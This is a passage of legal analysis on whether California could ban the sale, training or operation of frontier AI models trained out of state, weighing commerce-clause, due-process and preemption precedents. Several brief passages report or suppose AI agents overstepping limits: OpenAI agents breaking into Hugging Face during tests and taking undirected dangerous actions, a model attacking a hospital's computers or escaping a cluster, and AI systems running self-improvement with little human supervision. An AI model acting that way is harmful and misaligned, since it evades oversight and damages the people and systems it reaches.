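A cheaper method is distillation, in which a developer uses one model to help train another. A California sales ban could cover a small model distilled from a prohibited one, just as Proposition 12 covers meat from a confined sow's immediate offspring as well as from the sow. Otherwise a company could carry out the forbidden training run and sell a distilled model with much of the same capability in California. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to cover distilled models, according to a16z.

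The pork producers also alleged that they could not separate their Californian business from the rest, and they still lost. Their claim was close to saying that Proposition 12 forced them to change their whole production process, though Frazier writes that it did not.

An AI developer would find it easier than a meat processor to separate its Californian sales from the rest, because an online service deals with each user individually, while a processor has to trace cuts of meat through a long supply chain. Chief Justice Roberts worried about farmers who would have to comply even though they did not want to sell in California. An AI developer that did not want to sell there would only have to block its Californian users.

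Frazier also relies on the equality of the states, noting that Virginia had about 20 per cent of the population at the founding but no more authority over national matters than Delaware. Justice Gorsuch used the same principle in *Ross* to defend California's right to pass any law that a small state could. Gorsuch's version is easier to apply, since judges would not have to decide how large a state's market must be before the state loses control of what its shops sell.

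The two-models argument would be stronger if the California market were too valuable for developers to leave. They might then train only models they could sell there, and customers elsewhere would have to accept the same limit. Whether developers would do that depends on how much of their revenue comes from California.

### Can a company keep a model out of one state?

A company can withhold a model from Californians only if it can tell which users are Californians. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial court in New York reviewed the state's ban on certain online communications that it considered harmful to minors. The judge reasoned that nobody could close off material on the internet to users in another state, so New York was regulating people throughout the country. The court struck down the law both for its extraterritorial reach and under *Pike*, calling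 the burden "extreme".

If that were still true, a model available online anywhere would also be available in California, so a developer could comply with the ban only by withholding the model from everyone.

Two law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, argued in a 2023 article that *Pataki* rested on an outdated view of the technology. Online companies now routinely use geolocation, which estimates where a user is, for advertising, fraud detection, pricing and compliance with local laws. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, which they wrote after *Ross*, argues that internet companies have the same choices as pork producers, who could comply, separate their Californian products or leave the market. It also argues that a company's preference for one national service deserves no more protection than Exxon's preference for running its own petrol stations.

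They also cite a 2014 case involving CNN, in which the Ninth Circuit declined to strike down a California law requiring captions on online videos watched in the state. CNN could choose which states' users received the captions. A federal lawsuit against California's sales ban would be appealed to the same court, so this precedent would probably matter more than *Pataki*, which does not bind judges in California.

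Goldsmith and Volokh add the condition that a state should give companies a defence if they make reasonable efforts to keep the forbidden material out. Someone in Fresno can use a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be in Nevada. If California punished the developer for every such user, its only safe course would be not to release the model at all, and the reasoning in *Pataki* would apply again.

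They also doubt that a separate rule against inconsistent state regulations survived *Ross*. The Ninth Circuit's later decision in *Flynt* is less favourable to states, because it treats inconsistent rules for an "inherently national" activity as a possible burden under *Pike*. A developer would argue that frontier AI is such an activity, and the argument would be serious if states required incompatible training methods. But a company could comply with sales bans in all fifty states at once by not selling the model in the United States.

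*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 *Harvard Law Review* essay, makes a similar point using a more recent Supreme Court case. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the justices upheld a Texas law requiring certain pornography sites to check their users' ages, and recognised how much the internet had changed since its early years. The essay argues that burdens that once looked excessive may now be incidental, because companies can identify where users are and turn features on or off state by state. AI companies already adapt their products to different jurisdictions' privacy laws.

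*Paxton* was a free-speech case, so it does not decide what the commerce clause permits. But the decision makes it harder for a developer to persuade a judge that an online service cannot treat users differently by state. The developer would need evidence about its own systems.

### The industry's other complaints

a16z replies that leaving a state is harder than it sounds. Users can easily get around a block, and a developer might be liable under New York's law even if it had forbidden people to use its model there. Arnold & Porter, although it was writing for an industry group, thought a *Pike* claim "relatively unlikely to succeed" where a company can separate its markets, for example by blocking users according to location. The firm saw a stronger claim against a law that applied whenever anyone used a model in the state, even if the developer had never offered it there. California could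 reduce that risk by penalising a company for offering the model to Californians, not for every use of it.

The law would also have to identify the right seller. About 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). Suppose a developer supplies its model to a cloud company in Seattle, which sells access to a business in Los Angeles. If California fined the developer for the Seattle deal, the case would resemble the one Minnesota lost over drug prices. California would be safer if it fined the cloud company for the sale to Los Angeles.

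Open models are a harder case for the state. A developer that publishes a model's files for anyone to download cannot prevent people from running the model in California. It could obey a strict ban only by not publishing the files at all, which would also deprive people outside California of them.

Arnold & Porter could not predict how a court would rule on this. A judge might regard giving a model away as one of the "methods of operation" that the dormant commerce clause does not protect. The developer might do better if it proved that it could not pass on its costs, or that it could not survive by charging customers or showing advertisements. Political support for open release does not create a constitutional right to that business model, though a16z argues that open release is more than a business preference because the current and previous presidential administrations both supported it.

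California could avoid much of this dispute by letting developers publish a model's files but forbidding companies to host the model for Californian customers. Residents with enough computing power could still download and run it themselves, which would be a serious gap if open models became as capable as the best closed ones. But a ban that also covered publication would give challengers their strongest case.

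a16z also points out that all the leading models have free versions, so developers cannot recover the cost of obeying the law by raising the price. In *Ross*, it helped California that producers could pass on at least some of their costs. a16z concedes that a judge might treat free access as another business preference. The argument is also a poor fit for a sales ban, under which a developer would lose customers but have few new compliance costs to recover. And Anthropic, at least, earned less than 20 per cent of its 2025 revenue from subscriptions, Eastmoney reported, so most of its income came from customers who paid in other ways.

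The 10^26 threshold would exempt almost all start-ups' own models, but many start-ups build products on other companies' frontier models and would have to use weaker ones for their Californian customers. Much of this harm would fall on Californian businesses, which could complain to their own legislators, so a court would have less reason to suspect California of helping local firms at outsiders' expense.

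Frazier and Thierer warn against every state and city putting up its own digital barriers. They compare AI to the interstate trucking network and cite *Kassel*, the case on Iowa's truck-length limit. But trucks had to cross Iowa to reach other states, whereas a developer in Texas can serve New York without selling anything in California. The combined cost of many state rules could still be high, and developers could ask Congress for a single national rule. Even if California won under the commerce clause, developers could still challenge a sales ban on free-speech grounds.

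### Would losing California's customers halt training?

California is a very large market. Its economy produced output at an annual rate of $4.53 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). The Governor of California's *California's economy continues to dominate* (2026) puts the state's share at nearly 14 per cent of national output and 11.5 per cent of the population. Its share of output is close to its 13 per cent share of the pork market.

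California's share of AI use may be higher. Axios' *California is among the top states for AI use* (2025) reported that the state accounted for about 25 per cent of American use of Anthropic's Claude, more than twice its share of the working-age population. Singulariki's *AI in California*, a weaker source that unofficially presents Anthropic's data, gives 17.6 per cent for free and Pro accounts. The difference suggests that the 25 per cent figure should not be treated as fixed.

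Developers also sell abroad. Eastmoney reported that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, which leaves two-thirds from the American market. The table multiplies that two-thirds by three estimates of California's share. The last column is an inference that assumes revenue follows economic output or use.

| Basis for California's share | Share of US total | Implied share of Anthropic's worldwide revenue |
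|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 14% | 9% |
| Claude use on free and Pro accounts (Singulariki) | 17.6% | 12% |
| Claude use in the 2025 report (Axios) | 25% | 17% |

California's share of the world's consumer use is probably smaller. Nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude took place outside the United States in September 2025 (Malay Mail, 2025), so California would account for only about 4 to 5 per cent. Its share of revenue could exceed the estimates in the table, however, if a few very large customers are based there. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

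Losing 9 to 17 per cent of revenue would hurt a developer but probably would not stop it from training. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Losing 17 per cent of that revenue would have cost it about $780 million and increased its operating loss by less than a tenth. It had already kept developing models while spending far more than it earned. It would also lose only part of its Californian revenue if it could still sell permitted models there.

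Anthropic's computing contracts give it another reason to continue training. Almazora reported that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and must pay about 80 per cent of that, roughly $414 billion, however much computing it uses. Cancelling a training run would not reduce those bills. Anthropic could use the chips to serve existing customers instead, but it might then lose those in other states and abroad to competitors with newer models.

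Those fixed bills also make lost revenue more dangerous, because the company cannot cut them to match. Investors might finance fewer or smaller training runs, particularly if they expected other large states to copy California. A sales ban by California alone therefore seems more likely to slow frontier training than to stop it. This inference rests on one company's finances, and a developer with more Californian customers or less access to investors could react differently.

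A sales ban also would not cover a model that a company never sells. The San Francisco company could train a model in Texas and let its own researchers use it to design a successor, which is how recursive self-improvement might begin. To prevent this, California would have to regulate the company's internal use of the model as well as its sale.

### California as a customer

California could also refuse to buy frontier models for its own agencies. Under the market-participant exception, the dormant commerce clause does not restrict a state when it acts as a buyer or seller instead of a regulator. In *Reeves, Inc. v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court let South Dakota's state-owned cement plant serve the state's residents first during a shortage. Requiring private cement companies to do the same would have discriminated against interstate commerce.

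The exception would let California refuse to buy any model trained above 10^26 operations without defending the decision under *Pike*. Even Frazier recommends that states use purchasing standards to express their values. The state already has a contract to use as leverage. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would give California government workers expanded use of its products at a reduced price.

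The market-participant exception has limits. Alaska once sold timber from state land on condition that buyers process it in Alaska before shipping it out. In *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices concluded that a state may choose its terms in the market where it trades but may not use them to regulate a market beyond it. California could safely reject a particular model. It would face more legal risk if it refused to buy anything from a company that trained frontier models anywhere, or if it made its contractors boycott that company in their private business. Refusing to buy the models for state agencies would be much safer than banning their sale, but the developer would lose only one customer.

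## Could California order a company to stop training in other states?

California probably could not make a company stop training in Texas as general policy, even if the company had its head office in San Francisco. The Supreme Court has held that one state may not penalise a company to change conduct that is lawful in another. An emergency order against a model that was already attacking Californians would be more likely to survive a legal challenge, though no court seems to have decided such a case.

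Of the three kinds of law, only the company-wide order would directly stop the Texas run. The company could not avoid the order by giving up its California customers, which also makes the order vulnerable to a *Pike* claim.

### A Californian command in Texas

Suppose California orders the San Francisco company to stop every training run above 10^26 operations, and the company has one under way in Texas. The run is lawful there. Texas's AI statute, in effect since January 2026, forbids certain harmful uses but does not limit the size of a training run. Texan officials may want the investment and tax revenue. California would be overriding Texas's choice to allow the run, and Texans could not vote out the California officials responsible.

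Illinois lost *MITE* after trying to block share sales between people in other states, and California lost *Daniels Sharpsmart* after fining a company for how it treated waste in Kentucky and Indiana. A company-wide order to stop training would similarly restrict activity in other states and, unlike Proposition 12, would apply even if the product never reached California.

The law firm Arnold & Porter thought a hypothetical North Dakota law regulating AI development everywhere, based on the state's interest in "safe" AI, could be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The firm added that a law that does not distinguish between in-state and out-of-state conduct may be unconstitutional only when applied out of state. A court could therefore let California enforce its halt within the state but forbid officials to apply it in Texas.

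In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Frazier argues that the limits on regulating beyond a state's borders apply even when the state means well or Congress has neglected a national problem. Johnson reported that Newsom defended the November 2026 proposals as filling a vacuum left by the federal government. Frazier is right that inaction in Congress does not extend a state's authority beyond its borders.

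His other evidence is weaker. The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act said it would keep people safe in the city, the state, the country and the world, and Frazier treats such statements as tacit admissions that legislators want to regulate beyond their borders. But when a state makes a local factory clean up its smoke, it also protects people in the next state while regulating only its own factory. A company-wide order is a problem because the command itself would apply in Texas. Frazier concedes that courts disagree about which part of the Constitution forbids this, so a company would probably rely on due process as well as the commerce clause.

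### The sponge diver

California's best reply is that the company has its head office in the state, and a state has some authority over what its own residents do elsewhere.

The main precedent concerns Lambiris Skiriotes, a deep-sea diver from Tarpon Springs, Florida. Florida prohibited using diving suits and helmets to collect commercial sponges. In March 1938 he used them about six nautical miles off the coast, and the state convicted him. He argued that American waters ended at three miles, so Florida had no power over what he did beyond that line.

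In *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court found it unnecessary to decide where Florida's waters ended. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the United States may control its citizens' conduct on the high seas, and that Florida could do the same with its own citizens if it had a legitimate interest and its rule did not conflict with an act of Congress. Congress had limited only the size of the sponges people could take, so Florida could regulate the equipment they used.

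Skiriotes was a person who lived in Florida, whereas the San Francisco company is a corporation and may well be chartered in Delaware. Hughes relied on an earlier case about corporations, *The Hamilton* (1907), in which two ships owned by Delaware companies collided at sea and a Delaware citizen died. The Court applied Delaware's law on compensation for the death, partly because the companies existed "only by virtue of the laws of Delaware".

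A narrow reading of that reasoning gives Delaware, rather than California, power over the San Francisco company. That would be odd, because Delaware could then halt training by any developer it had chartered, even one with no staff there. California can offer a better reading, since the opinion in *The Hamilton* also mentioned conduct that the companies had "set in motion" in Delaware. Executives in San Francisco who approve and pay for a training run set it in motion in California. Federal law also treats a corporation as a citizen of both its chartering state and the state of its main office when deciding which disputes federal courts may hear. The Delaware charter therefore probably does not defeat California's argument.

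The location of the chips is a much bigger problem. The collision in *The Hamilton* happened "within no other territorial jurisdiction", and Hughes assumed that Skiriotes was also on the high seas, but a cluster in Abilene is in Texas. Hughes wrote that the United States may govern its citizens even in foreign countries, provided it does not infringe the rights of other nations, but he compared Florida's power with the national one only on the high seas. He also noted that no citizen of another state was claiming any right, whereas a halt in Texas would affect the cluster's owner, its workers and the company's customers in other states.

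*Skiriotes* would be a strong precedent if the company were training in international waters. For a training run in Texas, it helps California show a connection to the company, but it does not establish that the connection is enough to justify the order.

### Punishing what another state allows

The company would answer with two later cases in which a state objected to something that was legal elsewhere.

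In 1971 Jeffrey Bigelow, the managing editor of a Virginia newspaper, ran an advertisement offering to arrange abortions in New York, where they were legal. Virginia convicted him of encouraging abortion. In *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the conviction violated the First Amendment. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that Virginia could not have regulated the New York clinics or their charges, or prosecuted Virginians for going there. He wrote that a state does not gain power over another state's internal affairs merely because its own citizens' health may suffer when they travel.

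*Bigelow* is a free-speech case, and Virginia had conceded that it could not prosecute the travellers. Its reasoning also concerned people who chose to go to New York, whereas a dangerous model in Texas could harm Californians who never left home. Still, *Bigelow* makes a broad reading of *Skiriotes* hard to accept. If Virginia could not punish its own residents for what they lawfully did in New York, California cannot apply all of its laws to what a company does in Texas.

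*BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* is closer to the AI problem because it involved a company with one policy for the whole country. Since 1983, BMW had sold some new cars without telling buyers about minor repairs. Ira Gore, a buyer in Alabama, discovered that BMW had repainted his car, and a jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million as punishment. The jury reached the $4 million by counting similar sales in other states. Alabama's highest court reduced it to $2 million.

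The U.S. Supreme Court (1996) held that even the reduced award was excessive enough to violate due process. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress could require car sellers nationwide to disclose every repair, but no single state could. About 60 per cent of the repainted cars had gone to states where not disclosing the repair was not an unfair trade practice. Alabama could make BMW follow a disclosure policy in Alabama, but it could not impose economic penalties "with the intent of changing the tortfeasors' lawful conduct in other States".

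That sentence describes a company-wide order almost exactly. California could not avoid that limit by suing the company instead of passing a statute, because Stevens added that a state exercises its power through a court judgment as much as through legislation.

California would point out that when Stevens wrote that Alabama could not punish conduct that was lawful where it occurred, he added the qualification that the conduct "had no impact on Alabama or its residents". A training run that could lead to a catastrophe in California might have a very large impact. The company would point to his next sentence, which bars sanctions meant to deter conduct that is lawful elsewhere and contains no such exception.

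The facts of the BMW case help California a little more than the opinion's wording does. Gore had argued that only a change in BMW's national policy would protect Alabamians. Stevens found no evidence in the record that BMW could not follow Alabama's rule in Alabama and keep its old policy elsewhere. An AI developer can similarly withhold a product from Californians, but it cannot guarantee that a model that escapes from a Texas cluster won't harm them. California would need evidence that the danger came from the training itself, since a sales ban could deal with most dangers from the finished product.

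### Shutting down a model that runs in Texas

Lawyers do not appear to have published an opinion on whether the November proposals could apply to servers or laboratories in other states. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quoted an attorney, Parag Amin, who said that the law can require companies to develop or use a kill switch, much as it requires businesses to have fire extinguishers. The comparison supports a duty to prepare for a shutdown, but a Californian fire code applies to buildings in California, so the comparison does not show whether the state could regulate a data center in Abilene, Texas.

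Two weeks after the proposals appeared, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argued in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. That is a good reason for a federal law, but it does not by itself make a state law invalid, because states may regulate many things that Congress would handle better.

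The reach of a shutdown order depends on what it requires the company to do. Newsweek reported that the state's plan involves several layers of intervention, not a single on-off switch, so officials might be able to choose a step with a clear link to California. They could almost certainly order the company to cut off Californian users, even if the servers were in Texas, because the company would be ending a service in California. They could also order staff in San Francisco to use any shutdown controls they had there. That order would govern an act in California, although its main effect would be in Texas.

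An order to switch off every copy in Texas, including those serving customers in Ohio, would be harder to justify. If the model worked normally and officials only feared what it might do, a court would probably strike down the order under *BMW*. But if the model was breaking into a Fresno hospital's computers at that moment, California would be responding to an injury inside its borders.

Arnold & Porter thought that significant effects inside a state might give it enough connection to regulate AI work done elsewhere, but found the limit unclear. The old criminal-law rule, which Justice Gorsuch repeated in *Ross*, lets a state punish an outsider who intends to cause harm there and succeeds. That rule fits AI accidents badly because the developer usually intends no harm. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI described AI agents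 as able to take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Civil law is more flexible, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product that injures someone in another state even if it intended no harm.

The Supreme Court has long accepted that a state may seek protection from a danger in a neighboring state. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), fumes from copper works in Tennessee were destroying forests and crops in Georgia, and the justices agreed to restrain the companies. But Georgia had asked a federal court for that order rather than issuing one itself. California could likewise ask a federal judge for an emergency injunction, though it would need a legal claim that covered the danger, and a dangerous model might do a great deal of damage before the hearing.

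That delay is the best argument for letting California act first and defend itself in court afterwards. A court inclined to allow this could require strong evidence of imminent harm to people in California and an end to the order once the danger has passed. Without such limits, Texas could claim the same power to halt any California business it thought might put Texans at risk.

In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to Newsweek, he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing its agents without proper safeguards. The suit responds to a past incident, so it is much less ambitious than an order to stop a training run. But if Bonta asked the court to control OpenAI's tests in every state, the company could raise the same objection under *BMW*.

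### Capping research done elsewhere

The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, if applied outside California, would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than the shutdown power. A cap applies all the time, so the state usually could not cite an attack in progress to justify it. The cap would also restrict research that another state allowed and that might never harm anybody.

Within California, the cap would raise issues similar to those of a location ban, including how far the state could regulate researchers in San Francisco who directed work in Texas. But recursive self-improvement by definition needs few researchers. If systems on the Texas cluster proposed the design, started the run and supervised it, the company's California staff might do nothing except let it continue.

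The state's link to the work would therefore weaken just as the work became more dangerous. California could respond by regulating executives' decisions, for example by forbidding executives in San Francisco to authorise such research. Giving that authorisation would be an act in the state, and it would fit the phrase "set in motion" from *The Hamilton*. The company would again cite the art-royalty case. An executive who signs an order in San Francisco does more in the state than live there, but a court might still see the rule as a way to control research in Texas.

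California could instead apply the cap to sales, by barring companies from offering a model in the state if AI systems had designed it without human input. That would closely resemble Proposition 12. Banning all of a company's products because it did such research elsewhere would be riskier, since the models Californians bought might have nothing to do with that research. The state could cite *Flynt*, which let it deny cardroom licences to people who owned casinos elsewhere, but it would have to show why the outside research affected the safety of what the company did in California.

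The disclosure duty in the proposals would be easier to defend than the cap, because a company can truthfully report what its Texas laboratory does without changing anything there.

### Opposite orders from two states

If Texas merely permits frontier training, the company can obey both states by stopping. But if Texas ordered it to continue, the company would have to break one state's law. Texas might, for instance, forbid data centres in the state from carrying out another state's shutdown orders, or require the company to keep running a model that Texan hospitals depended on.

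The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but it does not rank one state above another. Frazier, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that California may not direct national affairs because the states are equal "in power, dignity, and authority." Hughes quoted almost the same words in *Skiriotes* to support Florida's power over its diver. Both uses make sense, because equality gives California as much authority over its residents as any other state has over its own, and gives Texas the same authority over its territory. When authority over residents and authority over territory conflict on land, the state where the activity takes place usually has the stronger claim. Otherwise each company would bring its home state's rules with it, and neighbouring data centres could operate under different laws.

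California would be in a stronger position if it had a final court judgment. Under the Full Faith and Credit Clause, states owe much more respect to one another's judgments than to one another's statutes, and a Texas court cannot refuse a valid California judgment just because it dislikes the policy. But the company could first argue in the California case that the order exceeded the state's powers, and if it won, there would be no judgment for other states to enforce.

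Texas could also ask the Supreme Court to hear a case against California directly. The justices often decline such cases. In 2021 they refused to hear Texas's complaint about California's ban on state-funded travel to Texas, over a dissent by Justices Alito and Thomas. The company's own lawsuit would probably move faster.

### Moving the head office

An order based on the location of the company's head office would lose most of its legal support if the head office moved. The executives would have to leave California, because changing the company's official address would not be enough. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts may hear a dispute, the Supreme Court held that a corporation's main place of business is where its senior officers direct and control its work.

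Moving a head office is still much easier than moving a whole company. Tesla moved its head office from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021 but kept a factory and many engineers in California. An AI developer could likewise keep its researchers in San Francisco and move its decision-making about training to Texas. If California threatened to halt all its training, the developer would have a strong reason to move, and the state would then lose tax revenue and its claim to govern the company's work elsewhere.

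The state could use a connection that is harder to move. Oldham's initiative counted frontier AI staff in California, so it could have covered a company with executives in Austin and several hundred researchers in San Francisco. Such a test would keep more companies covered by the law, but it does little to support the state's claim to control their clusters in Texas. Arnold & Porter warned that having employees in a state may not be enough.

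A company-wide order limited to firms run from California would at least avoid a discrimination claim, because it would hurt local companies and help their rivals in other states. But those rivals could continue training runs that were just as dangerous.

### Training abroad

If the company moved the run to Norway or the United Arab Emirates instead, *Skiriotes* would help California even less. Hughes spoke of the national government's power over Americans in foreign countries, but did not suggest that Florida could apply its sponge-fishing rules there.

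The commerce clause also covers trade with foreign nations, and the Supreme Court reviews state interference with that trade more strictly. In *Japan Line, Ltd. v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), Los Angeles and other local governments taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers while they were in California, although Japan already taxed them in full. The Court held that a state tax on foreign commerce must meet two extra conditions. It must not create a substantial risk that two countries will tax the same thing, and it must not prevent the United States from speaking with "one voice" in its commercial relations with other governments. The California tax met neither condition.

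A halt on training is not a tax, so the first condition applies only loosely, as a concern that two countries could give the company incompatible orders. The second condition is a serious obstacle. A foreign government that had invested in the cluster would complain to the federal government, and the two might be negotiating over chips or AI safety at the time. The federal government has already intervened in foreign access to frontier models with a directive to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which Hendrix (2026) assesses in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

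The "one voice" condition has become less strict since 1979. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Supreme Court let California calculate a multinational company's tax from its worldwide income, despite protests from foreign governments. Congress knew about the method and had not stopped it, and the Court held that executive branch statements without the force of law could not make the method unconstitutional. California would find it hard to use that reasoning to defend a company-wide halt on training. The state taxed only the share of income it attributed to business in California, whereas a company-wide order would restrict the company's training in Norway.

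## How can Congress or the president change what a state may do?

Congress can pass a statute preempting a state's halt on frontier training, even if the halt would survive every commerce clause challenge, or authorising a halt that courts would otherwise strike down. By early December 2026 it had done neither. The president can do much less alone. Donald Trump has told federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, but they still have to convince a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids those laws.

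### Letting states do what courts would forbid

For about 75 years the Supreme Court held that selling insurance was not interstate commerce, so states regulated insurers freely. The Court reversed itself in 1944, which exposed a large body of state law to challenge. Congress responded the next year by passing the McCarran-Ferguson Act, in which it declared that states should continue to regulate and tax insurance, and that courts should not treat Congress's silence as a barrier to their doing so.

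South Carolina taxed insurers from other states 3 per cent of the premiums they collected there, but did not impose the tax on its own insurers. Prudential, a New Jersey company, argued that this discriminated against interstate commerce. In *Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin* (1946), the Court upheld the tax without dissent. Justice Wiley Rutledge did not need to decide whether the tax would have been valid without the McCarran-Ferguson Act, because Congress had plainly said in the Act that it wanted such taxes to continue. He reasoned that Congress may use its power over interstate commerce in cooperation with the states as well as against them.

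A similar act for AI could let each state forbid frontier training, or the sale of models trained in a prohibited way. A California sales ban that exempted locally trained models would almost certainly fail a commerce clause challenge today, but it could survive one with Congress's permission.

Even if Congress authorised a state to restrict interstate commerce, other parts of the Constitution would still apply. Alabama taxed out-of-state insurers more heavily than its own. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* (1985), the Court held that the McCarran-Ferguson Act did not protect the state from an equal protection claim, and that favouring local companies over outsiders was not a legitimate purpose under that clause. Due process is a bigger obstacle for a company-wide order, since the Court relied on it in *BMW*. Congressional authorisation would therefore help California least with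 a company-wide order, where it needs the most help. If Congress wanted to stop the San Francisco company's run in Texas, it would face less legal risk by forbidding the run directly than by authorising California to stop it.

### Why federal support without a statute is weaker ground now

*Wunnicke*, the case about Alaska's local processing rule for state timber, also settled how clearly Congress must approve a state's restriction on interstate commerce. The Ninth Circuit had inferred that Congress approved of Alaska's rule because the federal government had long imposed much the same condition on timber from its own land there.

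Six justices disagreed. Justice Byron White wrote that Congress's intent to permit such a law must be "unmistakably clear", and that a state does not meet this standard by showing that its policy matches a federal one. He was concerned that a rule like Alaska's burdens people in other states, who cannot vote in Alaska. They do have representatives in Congress, and a clear statute shows that those representatives accepted that burden.

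The Court applied the same standard in *Taylor*, the baitfish case. Prosecutors had charged Robert Taylor under a federal act that enforced state wildlife rules, but the Court did not read the act as permission for Maine to discriminate.

The federal loans and drafting help that California had for its raisin program would clearly fall short of this standard. In *Parker*, Chief Justice Stone treated them as signs that the program did no harm to the national interest, not as authorisation. A court today could still take federal policy into account, as Justice Brennan did in *Northwest Central*, but he relied on an act of Congress that left gas production to the states. *Pike* also requires a judge to compare the burden on commerce with *local* benefits, which leaves less room for a federal agency's approval than Stone's open-ended weighing did.

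Suppose a federal agency paid California to inspect training clusters and praised its plan to halt the most dangerous runs. California could cite the agency's support as evidence that the danger was real. But that support would not exempt the halt from review, and the next administration could withdraw it.

### How Congress can override a halt

Congress can expressly preempt a state law by statute. Courts also find preemption where Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, or where a state law conflicts with a federal one. A conflict exists if nobody can obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

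California has already defended a halt on another industry against a preemption claim. In 1976 it barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a proven method of permanent waste disposal. Two utilities argued that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the ban. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that the federal government had taken over the regulation of nuclear safety, but it upheld the ban because it accepted that California was worried about the cost of plants that might have to shut down if they had nowhere to put their waste.

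If Congress took over AI safety as fully as it has taken over nuclear safety, California could no longer justify a halt to AI training by the risk of catastrophe, but it might still be able to pause new data centres because of water shortages and electricity prices. Congress has passed no such law, so California can still give safety as its reason for a halt.

The Constitution also limits how Congress can preempt state law. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures, so a valid preemption clause has to give private parties a right or a duty. He thought the Airline Deregulation Act passed this test because, although its text forbids states to regulate fares, in effect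 it gives airlines a right to set fares without state control.

### From a ten-year moratorium to a three-year one

The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws raised this problem. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, with some exceptions. An article in Lawfare argued that the provision probably conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to Congress. It also objected that states would be unable to act even if there were no federal standards.

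The constitutional objection was open to dispute, since supporters could have said that the moratorium gave AI companies a right to operate free of state rules, much as the airline law lets airlines set fares without state regulation. Supporters would have had more trouble answering the practical objection that the moratorium would have kept states from halting a dangerous training run and given no federal official the power to halt one.

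The Senate removed the provision on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The count overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the provision in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the vote showed that Congress was unwilling to preempt state laws without replacing them.

Later proposals paired preemption with federal rules. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already drawn Trahan considerable criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required large developers to address and disclose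 catastrophic risks. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argued that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50".

Frazier makes much the same argument against state rules. It is more persuasive when members of Congress make it, because they can enact a national rule for AI. A judge who thinks the country needs one can only strike down California's law and cannot replace it.

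The draft would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That phrase plainly covers a location ban and a company-wide order. California might argue that a sales ban targets sales rather than development, but it lost a similar argument in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). The state had banned the slaughter of pigs too weak to walk and the sale of their meat, but a federal act barred states from adding to its rules on slaughterhouse operations. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the act displaced the sales ban too, since otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed.

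*Harris* and *Ross* are consistent because no federal law covered the housing of pregnant pigs. A sales ban that the commerce clause allows can therefore still fail once Congress preempts state rules about how companies make the product.

A preemption clause aimed at state "laws" may also allow lawsuits, depending on its wording. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a state sought such a limit in court under its ordinary consumer or injury law, the company would have to show that Congress meant to preempt those claims too.

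In July, House members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described as bipartisan. It proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led separate negotiations. Their draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block the release of some unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

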